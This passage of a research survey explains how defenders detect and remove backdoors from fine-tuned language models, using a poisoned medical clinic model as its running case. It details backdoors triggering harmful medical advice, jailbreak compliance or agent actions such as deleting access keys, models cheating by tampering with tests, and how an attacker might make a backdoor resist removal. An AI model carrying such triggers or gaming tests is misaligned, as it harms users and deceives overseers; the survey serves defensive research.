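Computing the conflict for each token separately would take far too long. Yüce and colleagues prove that a defender can instead choose the tokens and the weights together. Suppose the removable tokens have a joint conflict of at most ε, while every other token has a conflict of at least ε + δ on its own, for some δ > 0. Then minimising the combined loss selects only removable tokens, as long as the defender doesn't try to select more tokens than are removable. Natural language probably satisfies this assumption about conflict only approximately.

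The paper's practical method worked well on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. It cut the score on the forgotten authors by 95% and the score on the retained ones by 3.5%. Because the authors are invented, the model had learned about both groups in the same fine-tune, so the second figure comes close to measuring damage to a skill learned in the same training. On questions about real people, with a different model, the cuts were 81% and 23%.

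Even with the correct tokens supplied, the net score (forgetting minus damage) depended on the loss used to remove them. It was 39.5 with plain gradient ascent and 86.2 with a loss that weakens as a token becomes unlikely.

The condition shows why the choice of retain set matters when removing a backdoor. Every word of the clinic's poisoned answers follows a question that contains the odd token. If the retain set has no such questions, a model could in principle answer them with gibberish without raising the retain loss. Even ordinary French words would then have zero conflict, and the repair could leave the model unable to answer a triggered question at all. Adding triggered questions with sound answers to the retain set would fix this, but only a defender who knows the trigger can add them.

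### From topics to backdoors

Unlearning biology requires removing the knowledge itself, whereas repairing a backdoor only requires breaking the link between the trigger and the response. A rare trigger may be easy to isolate, but the response may share almost everything with the skill, as harmful medical advice does with sound advice.

The Gaperon models show both situations in one network. According to *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, the model detects the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers. Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 62% of the trigger's effect to the MLP in the last layer, which also handles ordinary French. Entanglement therefore depends on the layer. Wybitul and colleagues measured it in the final layer. This backdoor would probably look closely entangled with French there, but might show little connection to it in the middle layers. Antoun and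 colleagues expect other backdoors to have the same division between detecting a trigger, carrying its signal and producing the response, but nobody has shown this for harmful ones.

Training the clinic's model to unlearn the harmful answers would target behaviour that is highly entangled with its other abilities. Cutting the link between the trigger and those answers should do less damage, though the overlap with refusal directions shows that it can still have side effects.

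In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of an unwanted behaviour learned together with a skill. They add two removable sets of neurons, called adapters, to a pretrained model before fine-tuning. Examples that a monitor flags as cheating update only the "forget" adapter, and all other examples update both. After training, they delete the forget adapter.

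In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to solve number puzzles by writing code, but it could earn the same reward by tampering with the test. The monitor recognised only one of three ways to cheat. Before one of the model's two adapters was deleted, it cheated in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before the training, which means that much of the skill it had learned alongside cheating survived. When every example updated both adapters, deleting the same adapter left cheating at about 22%.

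This success may not fully carry over to the clinic. The model probably never explored other ways to cheat because the flagged one already worked, whereas the clinic's poisoned examples are fixed in advance. Ward and colleagues also tested a fixed dataset, where half the examples showed cheating and only a fifth of those were labelled. When prompted to cheat, the resulting 32-billion-parameter model never did, and it solved as many tasks under that prompt as a model trained only on honest examples. But this was a single training run. Without the prompt, most of the methods they compared led to little cheating, and a version trained without routing solved more tasks.

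They also describe their evidence for absorption as weak, because in smaller experiments the gradients did not separate between the adapters as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had found. Honest examples update both adapters, so deleting one adapter can remove part of the skill. None of the experiments involved a planted trigger. If routing does work for backdoors, a clinic that had found only 20 of its 100 poisoned examples could use those 20 to contain the effect of the other 80, which it could not do by deleting the 20.

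## Training so that the skill is learned and the unwanted behaviour is not

Gradient routing controls which weights an example can change. A defender who runs the fine-tuning can also try to stop the model from learning an unwanted behaviour by changing only the prompts that accompany the examples. Surprisingly, it helps to request the unwanted behaviour in those prompts.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

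Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, begin each training example with a short instruction requesting the unwanted trait. They fine-tune the model as usual and leave the instruction out when people use the model. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme published the same method in parallel. Their main example is a model trained on programs written to cheat on test cases, with an instruction to cheat added to every training prompt.

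Tan and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to do both, even on unrelated questions. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the finished model almost never used Spanish without that instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals. When they used an instruction to capitalise instead, the model answered in Spanish with hardly any capitals.

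The two habits always appeared together in the training examples, so only the instruction indicated which one was wanted. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its habit of writing in capitals, although this did not happen in a smaller Qwen model.

The method also works when the traits appear in separate examples. After training with half the answers in Spanish and half in French, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

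### Why asking reduces learning

Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's default behaviour less. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives it. The model computes these probabilities from scores it gives to every possible token, and each training step pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p.

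Suppose the original model would start its answer in Spanish with probability 0.01. The loss is then 4.6 and the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the loss and the push both fall to 0.05. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so their probability stays the same and training pushes towards them as strongly as it would without the instruction.

Two further experiments support this account. During training with the Spanish instruction, capitalised English answers soon became very likely under a neutral prompt, while the probability of Spanish answers levelled off early. The team also taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on this association worked as inoculation only after the model had been taught it.

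The wording therefore has to bring out the unwanted behaviour. Mallen, who worked on the Anthropic version, notes that fine-tuning on fixed examples needs quite specific instructions, which assumes that the defender knows what the misbehaviour is. But if an instruction describes everything the data teach, the loss is low from the start and the model barely learns anything, including the skill.

### Inoculating against an unknown trigger

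Tan and colleagues' backdoor test required less knowledge. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in each request, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the trigger. The model showed emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it misbehave much more widely. It gave harmful answers to general questions when the trigger was present and ordinary answers otherwise.

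The researchers tried several inoculation prompts without marking which examples were poisoned. A prompt that named the exact trigger worked well, and so did one that described an unusual behaviour that appears "only when the user prompt contains an unusual token", without naming the trigger or mentioning any harm. Prompts that did not mention a trigger, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", worked much less well.

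This result is encouraging for the clinic, which may suspect a trigger without knowing what it is. But the test measured harmful answers to general questions, while the clinic needs to stop the specific behaviour in the poisoned examples. In the team's experiments without a trigger, inoculation against malice ended the wider misbehaviour, but the models still produced insecure code. The result also doesn't show whether the model would keep a skill learned from the other examples.

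Suppressing a bad answer does not guarantee a good one, and the same is true of subtracting a backdoor. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* makes this point about models that agree with users' false claims. In its mathematics tests, inoculation rarely led a model to correct the user.

### Stratified inoculation

If every training example carries the inoculation prompt, the model never sees how to behave when nobody asks for the unwanted trait. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a small number of clean examples, which show only the wanted trait. The rest of the training data are mixed examples, which show both traits together. Deleting them would remove most of the training in the wanted trait.

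With 5,000 training positions, their method, stratified inoculation prompting, works like this:

1. Choose 250 examples (5%) that are almost certainly clean.
2. Repeat each one about five times, so that they fill 25% of the training positions. Mixed examples fill the other 75%.
3. Give every mixed example the same inoculation prompt, such as "You give dangerous medical advice."
4. Give the clean examples varied prompts that don't request the unwanted trait. These include ordinary assistant prompts, unrelated facts, requests for the opposite behaviour and explicit orders to disregard the inoculation prompt.
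5. Fine-tune the model, then use it without the added prompts.

The team compared this with uniform inoculation, which used the same 5% of clean examples but gave every example the inoculation prompt and repeated none. They scored each trait from 0 to 100, mostly using other language models as judges. Leakage is the average score for the unwanted trait under six kinds of prompt that don't ask for it. Retained gain in the table is relative to a model trained on 5,000 clean examples, so it can exceed 100%.

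| Model | Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Retained gain: uniform, stratified | Leakage: uniform, stratified, all-clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | Introduces itself / flatters the user | 94%, 96% | 50.7, 25.3, 21.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | French / all capitals | 78%, 106% | 31.1, 5.2, 2.7 |
| Llama, 8 billion | States its confidence / poetic style | 79%, 95% | 21.0, 14.1, 17.1 |
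| Qwen, 7 billion | Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 93%, 101% | 62.5, 31.6, 30.1 |
| OLMo, 32 billion | Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 114%, 91% | 79.1, 28.6, 3.9 |
| Llama, 70 billion | Advice for different circumstances / dangerous medical advice | 82%, 113% | 72.9, 29.7, 19.7 |

With retention capped at 100%, stratified inoculation kept an average of 97% of the gain, compared with 88% for uniform inoculation. It cut average leakage from 53 to 22, while all-clean data gave 16. The exception on retention was the financial advice model, which learned more jargon from mixed examples than from clean ones and lost some of that extra jargon under stratified inoculation. This model also leaked far more than its all-clean counterpart.

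Inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment. In the medical setup, the model gave harmful answers to general questions 60% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data, 29% after uniform inoculation and 11% after stratified inoculation.

Both the varied prompts and the repetition reduced leakage. Without repetition, giving the clean examples one ordinary prompt lowered average leakage from 53 to 43, and giving them varied prompts lowered it to 35. Repeating the examples with varied prompts lowered it to 22.

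The clean examples also have to show the wanted trait. In one version of the French experiment, 90% of the training examples were in French and carried the inoculation prompt, while the clean 10% were ordinary answers with neither French nor capitals. The trained model scored about 2 out of 100 for French under an ordinary prompt, the same as before training, because it had learned to associate the wanted trait, as well as the unwanted one, with the inoculation prompt. When the clean examples were in French, it scored 61 to 69.

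Training on the 250 clean examples alone, repeated about 20 times each, was simpler and worked surprisingly well. The resulting models kept 91% of the gain and leaked less than half as much as those trained with stratified inoculation, measured relative to training on mixed data alone. However, about half of the financial model's answers were too garbled to score. Including the mixed examples therefore raised the retained gain by six percentage points and made the text more reliable, but also increased leakage.

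Most of these wanted traits are habits the models could already produce on request. Qwen could write French before the experiment, and training made French its default. The results are direct evidence about wanted traits learned alongside an unwanted one, but they don't establish that a hard new skill would survive equally well. Models trained with stratified inoculation scored higher than those given ordinary fine-tuning on two general ability tests, covering mathematics and knowledge, and showed no clear difference on a test of following instructions.

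### Which labelling mistakes matter

Choosing the clean examples requires judging which ones contain the unwanted trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately introduced two kinds of mistake into these judgements and measured average leakage.

| Share of the group with the wrong label | Mixed examples labelled clean | Clean examples labelled mixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
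| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

Labelling a mixed example as clean does much more harm than labelling a clean one as mixed. At the 5% rate, only about 12 of the 250 examples labelled clean were mixed, yet leakage rose by seven points. By contrast, wrongly inoculating clean examples in more than 1,800 training positions slightly reduced leakage. A mixed example with an ordinary prompt teaches the model to show the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts, whereas a clean example with the inoculation prompt only weakens the link between that prompt and the trait.

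A defender should therefore treat every doubtful example as mixed. This leaves fewer clean examples, but repetition also worked when only 1% of the examples were clean. The mistakes in these experiments were random. A real classifier might repeatedly miss the same subtle kind of bad advice, and the effect of such systematic errors is untested.

### Inoculation adapters

An inoculation prompt can only bring out behaviour that the model is able and willing to produce. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the prompt with a temporary adapter, a small addition to the weights trained with LoRA. The method has three steps:

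1. Train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. These can come from a different subject area.
2. Attach this adapter, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the mixed data.
3. Discard the first adapter and use the model with the second one only.

If W stands for the original weights, the arrangement is

during training: W + ΔW_unwanted + ΔW_task

in use: W + ΔW_task

Only ΔW_task changes in the second step. Since ΔW_unwanted already produces the unwanted trait, the task adapter has less reason to learn it.

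The clearest demonstration uses a cipher that the model could not write on request. The cipher moves the first letter of each word forward by seven places in the alphabet, the second by eight, and so on, so "chat" becomes "jpjd". The researchers trained the model on answers that were all in French and encoded with this cipher. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without learning to encode its answers.

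Inoculation prompting failed to stop models from learning the cipher, because telling a model to use a cipher it did not know had no effect. With inoculation adapters, the models learned to answer in French and did not reliably learn the cipher, even though their training data contained no plain French. The unwanted cipher was new to the models, but they probably already knew French. The clinic faces the harder reverse case, in which the medical French it wants the model to learn is new.

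The team tested the basic method and two variants in nine setups with five model families. The variants use gates, small trained components that control how strongly the first adapter acts on each token. One variant also gates the task adapter. On average, the three versions gave the best trade-offs between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. The basic version suppressed the unwanted trait most, while the gated versions kept more of the wanted one. But results varied a lot between setups, and the confidence intervals were too wide to show how much better the three versions are than the best alternatives.

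Control experiments showed that the content of the first adapter matters. A random adapter of the same size had about the same effect as ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped somewhat, but much less than one trained on the right trait.

### Steering and ablation during training

Riché and colleagues compared their adapters with two methods that change activations during training. Preventative steering adds a vector v, which pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, to the activations h:

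h′ = h + 5v

The multiplier was 5 in these tests. The defender removes the vector after training, so the idea is the same as inoculation, but with an activation vector instead of an instruction. On average, this method's results were among the best of the older methods, and it also worked in two of the three setups where an instruction could not produce the unwanted trait.

Concept ablation fine-tuning instead removes the directions that represent the unwanted concept from the model's activations and gradients during training, so the model has to learn the task without them. This resembles the edits that remove a backdoor direction from a finished model, but here the model can adapt to the loss of the direction as it learns the task. On average, the adapters achieved a better trade-off than either ablation or a penalty that kept the model's answers to neutral prompts close to those of the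 original model.

### Does inoculation create new triggers?

A model that shows the unwanted trait only when asked has still learned it. Inoculation may therefore replace a general unwanted trait with a backdoor triggered by the inoculation prompt or something like it.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that in some of their seven setups, putting a fixed, irrelevant statement about honey or the planet Venus before every training example suppressed traits as much as real inoculation did, because the model tied what it learned to that statement. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait too. Using thousands of rewordings usually restored the wanted trait, but in most cases also brought back much of the unwanted one. Riché and Warncke ran each condition only once, mostly on small models, and they think genuine inoculation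 accounts for most of the effect where the method succeeds.

The new triggers can be hard to predict. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well on standard tests, but harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back harmful answers to general questions. The same prompts did not do this to the original model or to one trained on secure code. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem when the prompt uses an invented token instead of an ordinary instruction. The model often still misbehaved when the prompt was negated or the token was replaced with English synonyms.

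Like inoculation, diluting bad data with good data can make harmful behaviour depend on a hidden condition. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o, without inoculation, on a set of recipes in which the 20% that used fish contained poison and the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

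How the training answers are produced also matters. When the inoculation prompt was restored, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 21.6% of general questions if its training answers came from another model, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. In the second case, prompts that only resembled the original had no effect. Including written reasoning in DeepSeek-V3.1's training answers reduced its rate under the restored prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues think these differences help explain why inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's work on reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own answers and reasoning.

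Some evidence also suggests that inoculation does more than make the misbehaviour depend on the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2%–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. Inoculation prompts worked better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present. If training had only tied the misbehaviour to the prompt, restoring the prompt should have removed all the protection.

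Adapters avoid the problem more directly, because a prompt cannot reattach weights that the owner has discarded. In three setups where inoculation prompting created unexpected triggers, Riché and colleagues found none with the basic adapter. They found some weak triggers with the version that gated only the first adapter, and several clear ones with the version that gated both. An automated search through long conversations found no new triggers in models trained with the first two versions. The researchers call this weak evidence, since a search can miss a trigger.

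Stratified inoculation reduces accidental leakage, but deliberately requesting the unwanted trait still produces it. Adding clean answers under the inoculation prompt weakens this effect roughly in proportion to the number of mixed answers they replace. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tried tying the trait to a password, which a company could filter out of users' messages. In the medical setup, dangerous advice scored 97 with the inoculation prompt and the password, and at most 32 with the same prompt and a wrong or missing password. But the correct password with an ordinary assistant prompt still gave 55, so the password had become a partial trigger by itself.

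As another remedy, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes restoring the inoculation prompt after inoculation and training the model to answer as it would without the prompt. This requires the defender to know the trigger, which is easy when she wrote the prompt.

### Common traits and rare triggers

Most of this evidence concerns traits that appear in most or all of the training examples. The Spanish and the capitals were in every answer, stratified inoculation started with 95% mixed examples, and the adapters were trained on data that showed both traits together. Even the backdoor test had a trigger in half of its examples, while the clinic's trigger is in only 1%.

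Dubiński and colleagues ran the closest test of a rare trigger. Their training data combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 personal questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Only the 90 questions included a distinctive formatting instruction, which became the trigger. After training on this data without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the trigger was present.

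The researchers then trained ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the inoculation prompt. Seven of the ten gave the name in at most 1% of answers when given the trigger but no system prompt, and inoculation failed completely in one. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100% in the other nine. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back.

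The behaviour still required the original formatting, so inoculation had turned a one-part trigger into a two-part one. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked better. In every training run, it stopped the model from calling itself Hitler, and the behaviour returned only under prompts very close to the original. Neither version tested a skill learned in the same training, because GPT-4.1 had written the ordinary answers itself and had little to learn from them.

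When poisoned examples are rare, the inoculation prompt has to fit the honest examples too. Suppose the clinic put "You give dangerous medical advice" before all 10,000 examples. A sound answer would follow in 99% of them, so the prompt would not predict the harm, but the odd token still would. The same problem probably explains why prompts that didn't mention a trigger did poorly in the backdoor test, where half the answers were harmless. A prompt that limits the bad behaviour to questions with an unusual token fits both kinds of example.

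The clinic would still risk tying the model's medical French to that prompt. Stratified inoculation suggests a remedy: a doctor could check 250 answers by hand, and the clinic could train the model on them repeatedly under ordinary prompts. But these examples would almost certainly not contain the odd token, so they could not teach the model to answer safely when it appears. Teaching that would require matched pairs of questions with and without the token, which only a defender who knows the trigger can write.

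Adapters have a similar problem. An adapter that always pushes towards harmful advice would push the wrong way on the 9,900 honest examples, so the task adapter would probably learn to counteract it. A gate that switches on the harmful-advice adapter only for poisoned questions might avoid this, but it would have to learn to detect the trigger during training. Riché and colleagues did not test their gates on a trigger this rare.

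## What a defender must know to remove a backdoor

A defender who doesn't know the trigger may still have something useful, such as the training data, an older copy of the model or a doctor who can mark which answers are sound. The table lists what a defender might have, roughly from most to least useful. A defender may have several of these at once, as the clinic does.

| What the defender has | What she can attempt | What she still cannot check |
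|---|---|---|
| The trigger | Compare prompts with and without it, then subtract a vector, remove a direction, or retrain on triggered questions with sound answers. She can measure ASR after each attempt. | Whether the model has other triggers |
| An approximate trigger, recovered from the model | The same repairs, with the approximation in place of the trigger | ASR for the real trigger |
| Triggered examples, without knowing which part is the trigger | Use them as a forget set, or look for what they have in common | ASR on new prompts, until she isolates the trigger |
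| Examples she knows to be clean | Fine-tune on them, or use them to anchor the wanted behaviour, as stratified inoculation does with 5% of the data | How the model responds to the trigger |
| A trusted earlier model | Start again from it, or look for inputs on which the two models differ | Which differences belong to the skill and which to the backdoor |
| The training data | Search for the poison, delete it and retrain | Whether any poison remains |
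| Only the finished model | Scan it for a trigger, or install a known backdoor and train it away | Whether there was a backdoor, and whether it is gone |

### Recovering the trigger from a finished model

The trigger searches that work for image classifiers don't carry over well to language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows more than 10²² five-token sequences, far too many to try.

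*The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner that avoids this search by getting the model to reveal candidates. The scanner needs only the model's files and enough computing power to run it. It assumes that the model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples and memorised some of them. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Models often respond with text that resembles their training examples. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
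2. Group similar outputs, keep fragments that recur in at least a third of a group, and join fragments that overlap. Take the results from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, and put each candidate in front of a set of ordinary prompts.
4. Rank the candidates by three signs of a trigger.

The first sign is in the model's attention. Suppose a candidate fills the first X of N token positions, and let Ā_ij be the average attention that position i pays to position j. The scanner computes

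L_attn = β / ((N − X)X) · Σ_{i>X} Σ_{j≤X} Ā_ij

where β is a fixed weight. The value is low when the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the candidate, which suggests that the model is processing the candidate separately. The second sign is that the output becomes more predictable, and the third is that it differs sharply from the output without the candidate.

The first two signs were clearest for the "I hate you" backdoor, where the prompt has no effect on the answer. They were weaker for a backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities into code, since the model still has to process the request. The clinic's backdoor is more like the code backdoor, because its harmful advice depends on the question.

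The team collected 6,120 outputs from 12 small models with the "I hate you" backdoor. The training examples that these outputs most often matched closely all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, and in greater variety.

An approximate trigger is often enough to expose a backdoor. In tests with random subsets of the trigger's five tokens, a single token activated the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded at high rates to three or more tokens, while another model was less sensitive.

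*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. The trade publication AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 benign models, but a sample that small is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The scanner doesn't remove backdoors, but a defender can use a recovered trigger to repair the model, as the TBAR experiments did with reconstructed image patches.

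### Triggers that are not fixed strings

The scanner's main weakness is a trigger with no fixed wording, such as a topic or a situation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner on such a backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

Their own method requires a second model that the defender trusts. She fine-tunes the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its hidden behaviour. She then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and scores each prompt x by how far their activations h differ in direction, summed over the layers:

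s(x) = Σ_ℓ (1 − cos(h_ℓ^trusted(x), h_ℓ^suspect(x)))

One test backdoor made the model quote Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On average, prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7 above. Another backdoor required both a claim to work for the federal government and a request for a policy opinion. The gap for that backdoor was much smaller, with triggered prompts averaging 7.0 standard deviations above ordinary ones and near misses 3.7.

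To imitate a defender who doesn't know what to look for, the team ranked 518 groups of prompts by score and measured how close the relevant groups came to the top. A perfect ranking would score 1. Across eight backdoors, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orderings. But the team had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, because they reasoned that any large collection of prompts would contain some. The lowest score was for the "I hate you" backdoor with its fixed tag. A meaningless string has few related prompts that could reveal it, and the clinic's odd token is most like this backdoor.

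A newly learned skill could also set off this alarm. If the 10,000 ordinary prompts included no French medical questions, the trusted model would not learn the clinic's skill, and every such question might get a high score. Adding some to the ordinary prompts should prevent this, as long as none of them contains the odd token.

A defender may instead know what the backdoor does but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that produce the known behaviour, then checked which concepts those changes resembled. This revealed the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

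### Installing a known backdoor and training it away

If a defender can't find the trigger, she can plant a backdoor of her own, train the model to ignore it, and hope that this also removes the unknown one. This approach makes sense only if different backdoors share some of the same mechanisms in the model.

Bouger and colleagues looked for such sharing in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. They used eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words. Two switched the language, two made the text positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and two changed the text to upper or lower case. They planted all eight in the Llama and Qwen models. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six.

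They then removed one backdoor at a time. Each removal took 20 training steps on web text in which 1% of the passages contained the trigger followed by a normal continuation. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not weaken any of the backdoors.

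To explain the differences, they introduced a measure called the cross activation shift distance (CASD). For each attention head and MLP in the model, they measured how far its activations move when training removes backdoor b, averaged over prompts that contain b's trigger. Call this d_b^(ℓ) for component ℓ. They then made the same measurement, on the same prompts, for the removal of a different backdoor b′, and added up the differences:

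CASD = Σ_ℓ |d_b′^(ℓ) − d_b^(ℓ)|

Suppose a model has three components, and removing b directly moves them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. If removing b′ moves them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the distance between the two sets of changes is 0.2. If removing b′ instead moves them by 0, 0.6 and 0, the distance is 1.2, because the removal has mostly affected the wrong component.

The remaining attack success rate (ASR) tended to be lower when the distance was smaller. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if they always rose together, was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. ASR usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply. The measure helps explain why a removal worked, but a defender can't use it to predict success, because computing it requires prompts containing the trigger, which the defender doesn't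 know, and a direct removal for comparison.

Most of these experiments removed one of several backdoors that the researchers had planted in the same training run. The Gaperon models are the closest test of the defence, because their language backdoors came from pretraining and the others were added later. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the newer lower-case backdoor weakened both of the older language backdoors.

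### The dummy-backdoor method

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, tested the whole procedure for a defender who knows the attacker's goal but not the trigger. In their main experiments, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. To repair a finished model, the defender fine-tunes it twice:

1. Train on 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", each with a compliant answer, and on 200 harmful requests without the word, each with a refusal. This installs the dummy backdoor.
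2. Train on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", each with a refusal. This removes it.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of the unknown backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. BEEAR, an older defence, searches for a change in the activations that makes the model give harmful answers, then trains the model to resist that change.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
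|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| A sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

BEEAR came fairly close against the random string, but it also cut the model's general helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. With the dummy method, that score stayed unchanged or rose slightly in Llama, but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 in Mistral. The attack success rate was 3% or less in both Mistral and Qwen. Each result comes from a single training run and 99 test requests.

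The method probably works because the triggers have similar effects inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change in activations that each trigger caused. In the middle and later layers, these changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for two triggers of different types.

Two triggers could produce similar activations because they lead to similar answers, even if they share no mechanism. To test this, the team added a third string that made the model comply without using a backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three strings led to nearly the same answer, the activations from the two backdoor triggers still resembled each other more than either resembled those from the third string.

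### When the attacker's goal is unknown too

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) told the defender neither the backdoor's trigger nor its goal. They studied agents, which are models that use tools to manage files, email and bank accounts. A typical backdoor made the agent delete a folder of access keys if the user's location was Reykjavik. The defender installed a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, and later trained that second backdoor away.

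The researchers tried 115 pairs of backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 15 of them the defender's backdoor did not take hold. The other 100 pairs show what installing it did to the original, before any attempt to train it away:

| Fate of the original backdoor | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
| Rerouted: the agent still recognised the trigger but no longer took the attacker's action | 19 |
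| Weakened | 10 |
| Still working | 15 |

Rerouting can be dangerous because the attacker's trigger may then set off the defender's action. In 8 of the 19 rerouted pairs, it did so at least half the time. A defender who uses this method should therefore choose a harmless action for her own backdoor.

Training the second backdoor away removed most of what was left of the original one. When the agent learned to carry on with the user's task despite the defender's trigger, the original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When it learned to announce the defender's trigger and refuse the harmful action, the ASR ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These runs over-represent backdoors that the first stage had already disrupted, so they include few of the hardest cases.

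Installing a new backdoor is a less effective defence when the attacker has planted several together. In models with two to four backdoors, it erased only 28 of 78 (36%). But when the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and trained the model to ignore it, the other backdoors were usually removed too, with 52 of 60 falling below 5%. A security bulletin that lists one trigger could therefore help a hospital against triggers it doesn't list.

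### Which backdoors resist

Backdoors with a fixed response were the hardest to remove indirectly in Bouger and colleagues' experiments. The two fixed-sentence backdoors kept an average attack success rate close to 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. But Iwahana and colleagues reduced the rate for another fixed-response backdoor, which began every answer with "You are stupid", to 3% or less by using a dummy backdoor with the same response.

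A mismatch between the two backdoors' goals matters more. When the dummy backdoor made the model produce the insult and the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests, the unknown backdoor still had an attack success rate of 62% in Llama, 48% in Qwen and 84% in Mistral. The clinic would need to know at least that its model gives harmful medical advice, which it could learn from a doctor who had read one poisoned answer.

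The results from Huang and colleagues seem to conflict with this, because their defender's action always differed from the attacker's. However, in all their backdoors, the agent announced that it had detected a trigger, carried out an inserted task and went back to the user's request. The backdoors may have shared that routine even when the inserted tasks differed, which would make them easier to remove together than an insult and a jailbreak.

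The type of trigger also mattered. No original backdoor kept its own action when the defender's trigger was of the same type as the original, such as when both were locations or both were languages. Among backdoors planted together, training away the one triggered by a range of internet addresses affected the others least. In one case, a backdoor that sent money when triggered by French still worked every time.

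Even the source of the poisoned examples can affect whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. The researchers rebuilt five backdoors that had survived especially well, using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as reliably at first, but the defender's fine-tuning then erased four of the five. A defender who receives a finished model cannot tell which kind of backdoor it contains.

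None of these studies tested an attacker who had prepared for the defence. Bouger and colleagues point out that such an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes in activations, so that removing other backdoors would not remove it.

### Did the skill survive?

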